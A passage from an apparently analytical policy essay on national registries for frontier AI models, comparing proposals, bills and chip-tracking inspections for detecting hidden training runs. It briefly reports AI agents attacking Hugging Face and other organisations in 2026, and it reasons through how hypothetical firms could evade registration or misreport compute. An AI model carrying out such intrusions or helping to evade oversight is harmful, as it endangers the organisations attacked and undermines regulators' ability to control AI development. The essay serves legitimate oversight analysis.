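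The other ways in which news got out were also poor at revealing unknown developers. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, and Hugging Face, which did notice, could not identify the attacker. If an unknown developer's agents had carried out the same attack, the public might still not know who was responsible, as was the case between 16 and 21 July. Reporters mostly watch companies they already know. There may have been one real leak, which also concerned a famous company. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks* (2026), a post on a little-known website, reported in late March that word of an unreleased Anthropic model had got out.

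Rumour is perhaps the best of the informal sources, because researchers at rival companies know one another. The rumour that OpenAI heard on 1 September turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. It was partly wrong, since the two men had solved a related problem about fluids, not Navier–Stokes itself. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed. An official acting on such a rumour would struggle to know whom to contact.

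Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that an unknown frontier developer exists, and a 10% chance that the news would expose it within a year if it does. After a year without such news, her estimate should fall only to about 18%, which is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8. If the chance of exposure were 60%, her estimate should fall to about 9%.

The right figure depends heavily on the size of the run, since the largest runs are the hardest to hide. The cases of 2026 give little reason to think outsiders would notice a run just above 10^26.

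## Proposals for a national registry of AI models

Since 2023, researchers have proposed national registries that would give officials a list of the most advanced models. US officials had no such list when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the proposed registries would collect more information than the American state laws require, and some proposals would ban the use of any unregistered model. The proposals differ mainly in whether companies would file before training or only before release, and in whether officials would have other information to check the filings against.

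### Sorting the careful from the evasive

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argues that governments should begin with basic facts about who is building the most advanced models. Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor, advised OpenAI. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the article, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

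Companies would have to register any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. They would describe its size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights or the data. The article doesn't set a filing date, but deploying an unregistered model would be illegal, so a company would have to file by release at the latest. It couldn't report a model's known abilities until the model existed, so the registry would list finished models rather than training runs. Filings would be confidential, and the article doesn't mention any independent record that officials could check them against.

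Hadfield and her co-authors expect most companies to comply because most mean no harm. They argue that if registering is easy and protects trade secrets, a company that still avoids it may deserve a closer look from law enforcement.

Suppose 100 companies have to register, and two stay away because they have something to hide. If the other 98 fail to file at the 6% rate found in the clinical trial studies, about six of them will be missing too. An official who investigates one of the eight missing companies has a one in four chance of picking a dishonest one, compared with one in fifty if she picks from all 100. But to know which companies are missing, she needs the names of all 100, and the registry doesn't include them. A dishonest company could also register but leave out a model. Birch, which kept its largest model for its own engineers, would file for its two released models and look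 as scrupulous as its competitors.

The article's proposal deals better with Alder, the unknown start-up. Governments would make it illegal to buy the services of an unregistered model, so customers would ask for proof of registration. Alder could still train in secret, but it would struggle to sell the model. Read strictly, the ban would also cover Birch's engineers, but no customer would ask them for proof.

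### A longer form, due at release

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the idea in detail. Hadfield co-wrote this report too. Its registry would cover any model that crossed one of four thresholds:

- 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- 10^14 tokens of training data;
- 10^12 active parameters (some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time);
- 10^23 FLOP, if the model specialises in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

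A company would register a model before giving the public access to it. It would report the model's size, its compute across all training stages, the amount and type of its training data, its general design, how the company protects the weights, and the results of any safety tests. The registry would not require particular tests or safety standards. The company would have to review its entries twice a year, which McKernon and colleagues think is often enough. They considered the quarterly reports in the 2024 federal proposal a constant burden that would reveal little extra information.

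Several of these figures can be checked against each other, which makes a false one harder to hide. Suppose Cedar, the company that reports half its true compute, used 2.8×10^26 FLOP but registers 1.4×10^26. It also reports 1.5×10^12 active parameters and 3×10^13 tokens. The standard approximation, six times the parameters times the tokens, gives 2.7×10^26 FLOP for pre-training alone, almost double Cedar's figure. To hide the discrepancy, Cedar would have to falsify its parameters or tokens as well. McKernon and colleagues want the compute figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment, but don't explain who would make that assessment.

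The form is less useful in other respects because it has a field for the release date but none for the training dates. An entry therefore could not contain a contradiction like the one in He Jiankui's registry entry. A company would give the combined speed of the clusters it used, but an official can't calculate the compute from that speed without knowing how long the run lasted.

Companies could also group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by about 20%, did much better on a test of a dangerous ability, or came out long after the first registration. Otherwise the company would report only the version's name. For example, if Birch released a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, then a version with another 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, compute would rise by 15% and Birch would report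 only the new name. The EU's rules seem to require even less, because the Commission treats both versions as one model.

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on business customers to enforce registration. These customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as banks must verify their customers' identities. McKernon and colleagues would also fine developers a percentage of annual turnover. They don't suggest a percentage, but they point to the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6% of its turnover.

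The weakest part of the plan is its timing. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that other industries file earlier. Drug companies must apply to the FDA before they test a new drug on people, pesticide makers register before manufacture, and regulators review nuclear plants from the design stage. They argue that early filings would be less reliable, that many models never reach the public, and that governments don't yet have the staff. They add that all these industries register a product before it can harm the public. By that standard, registering AI models at release is too late, as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face shows. They accept that a model could do harm during testing, and want governments to monitor development in the long term.

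*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that governments require developers to register frontier systems whether or not they plan to release them. It also suggests requiring developers to document their computing resources, including how they use them, where the clusters are and which companies provide them. Under both rules, Birch could avoid registering its third model only by giving false information about both its models and its computing resources.

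### Approval before training

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that companies report the training run itself. At first, they would notify the government before a large run. Later, they would have to submit a reasoned case that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually, regulators might have to approve each run, as they do rocket launches. The plan builds on a federal reporting duty that Trump later revoked, but a new law could follow the same steps.

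The regulator could refuse approval only to companies that ask for it, so Belfield also proposes checks that don't depend on the developer's own filing. Large data centres would send auditors regular, anonymised reports on how much they were using their chips. In one proposed method, the auditor sends a small computing task to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor doesn't see what the chip is calculating. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that the auditor can't tell a secret run from an experiment. The test would work best on chips that their owner had declared idle.

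Belfield would also give every advanced chip an identity number and record each transfer in a registry, starting with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the largest American cloud providers. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Inspectors would check only a random sample, which he thinks would probably be enough because a large run needs so many chips.

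A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the registry lists 15 million chips and a secret developer has diverted 50,000 of them, or 0.33%. An inspector who checked whether 1,000 random chips were where the registry placed them would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. With 20,000 diverted chips, still enough for a run of 10^26 operations in six months, the chance would be about 74%. Some chips would appear missing because of clerical errors, which the inspector would have to rule out. The method also detects only diverted chips, and Alder's rented chips and Birch's own would all be where the registry placed them.

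| Proposal | What a company files | When | Who can read it | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | An entry for a finished model | Before deployment | Government | None |
| McKernon and colleagues | An entry for a finished model | Before public release | Government; anyone can look up whether a model has an entry | None, though business customers must check for an entry |
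| Belfield | Notice of a training run, later a safety case | Before training | Government and outside assessors | Usage reports, inspections, chip registry |

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not adopted any of these plans. The FRONTIER Act comes closest in some respects. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of AI developers, depending on their revenue and resources, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive registrations and incident reports.

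Other federal proposals would register evaluators or license companies instead of registering models. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan, not yet a bill, to license AI companies as governments license banks. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. If the certificate had to state that the company had reported all its training runs, Birch's managers would risk prosecution by signing it.

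A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses the problem of unreleased models more directly. It would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Birch's engineers use their hidden model for that kind of work.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear and that the states may move faster. New York has already opened its registration portal for large developers. A spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

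### Compute as the trigger

Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it gets worse with time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a company could match a rival's 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would miss the second model even if the two were equally dangerous.

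Their answer is to use several measures. A model with a trillion active parameters and 10^13 tokens of training data would need about 6×10^25 FLOP, too little to reach the compute threshold, but it would qualify by size. They would also add tests of dangerous abilities once such tests are reliable. This works well for a registry that companies join at release, because officials can test a finished model. Belfield wants notice before training, so he has to rely on compute. Proposals like his could reveal more hidden work, but they are more exposed to this objection.

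Belfield wants the threshold to rise so that the rules cover only a few frontier systems, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. An agency might need to change it often, and some proposals would make that difficult. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would define advanced systems as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

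Changing the form could be slow too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more people. By its account, an agency that licenses models would probably have to submit a new request each time it updated its safety requirements. A registry would probably have the same problem whenever developers found a new training method that its questions did not cover.

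### Who bears the burden

Honest companies would comply, but the registry would miss any run that a company was determined to hide. The paperwork would cost little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Companies may worry more about the regulation that could follow. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a way to bring in excessive regulation, but they list licensing, audits, mandatory off switches and enforced pauses among the measures it could make possible. As with the 2024 federal proposal, a company near the threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

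Hadfield and colleagues reply that the registry helps honest companies by directing suspicion elsewhere. That benefit is modest, and it depends on officials finding the companies that didn't file. Belfield's proposal offers a more concrete reward, because only companies that submit to oversight could build up large numbers of advanced chips. A company caught hiding a training run would lose access to the next generation of chips, which matters because older chips soon stop being competitive. Losing access could hurt a company far more than a fine, but regulators would still have to discover the hidden run.

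### Runs in other countries

A national registry has limited reach over a company that trains its models abroad. McKernon and colleagues would partly solve this by requiring foreign developers to register in the United States if they want to sell to American businesses. They also hope that countries will recognise one another's registrations. Neither measure would reveal a model that its owner trained and used entirely abroad.

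Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set common rules and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement, countries that make advanced chips would not export them to countries that broke the rules. Critics object that software is not like uranium. Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can monitor.

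He acknowledges two larger difficulties with his plan. He thinks China would probably stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the US, its objections to export controls, and fears of espionage. The agreement would give other countries little leverage over a developer with Chinese-made chips, and Huawei already has a large site in Inner Mongolia. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge, concentrated clusters. If developers can spread a run over many small sites, as Rahman expects, inspectors would have many more sites to find.

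It would also take time. The IAEA did not agree on its model inspection arrangement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

### A secret file or a public one

All three proposals would keep most of what companies submit from the public. The case for secrecy is strong, because a file on every advanced model would attract spies and governments have lost sensitive records before. McKernon and colleagues cite a 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management by hackers based in China, which affected 22.1 million records. They would therefore exclude the locations of data centres and any design details that would let somebody copy a model.

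But those omissions also make the registry worse at finding hidden work. An inspector needs to know where the chips are and what they were doing on a given date, and a saboteur or a competitor would want the same information. Companies already hold it, so filing it would create a second place from which it could be stolen. The agency could reduce that risk by leaving detailed logs with the data centres and requesting them only when a filing looked wrong.

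Secrecy also means that only government officials can notice that a filing looks wrong. Anyone can search a trial registry, which is how Regalado found Dr He's entry and researchers counted the universities' overdue results. If officials don't compare confidential filings with anything else, a false entry can go unnoticed for years.

Officials may not have time to check registrations, because this work would compete with the new Under Secretary's other duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the House bill, lists some of these duties, including writing rules for safety frameworks, licensing independent verification organisations and reviewing the act's thresholds.

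If each informed reader has a 1% chance of noticing a false entry in a year, five officials would together have about a 5% chance, and 300 outside readers about 95%. This overstates the outsiders' advantage, since officials can demand records and most outsiders would know little about a company's internal work. Still, officials would have to be much better at noticing false entries to make up the difference.

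Governments could let more officials read companies' reports without making them public. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then spot a company that told two states different things, though each additional office with access would increase the risk of a leak.

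McKernon and colleagues would make one exception to secrecy by letting anyone look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. Customers need this to obey the law, and outsiders could use it to check every well-known public model. An engineer at Birch who searched for the hidden model and found no entry would prove nothing by it, because companies have to register only the models they release.

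The registry would be more useful if companies had to register runs before training. The agency could then publish only the number of runs each company had registered that year. An engineer who knew that their company had started three runs would know something was wrong if the agency listed two. Someone at the company's cloud provider or a supplier of its training data might notice too. Competitors would learn that a new model was coming, but not the size or purpose of any run. McKernon and colleagues worry that information about rivals could push developers to rush and neglect safety. The agency could reduce that pressure by publishing the numbers a year late, but a company's engineers might then have been using an unregistered model for months before anyone could spot the discrepancy.
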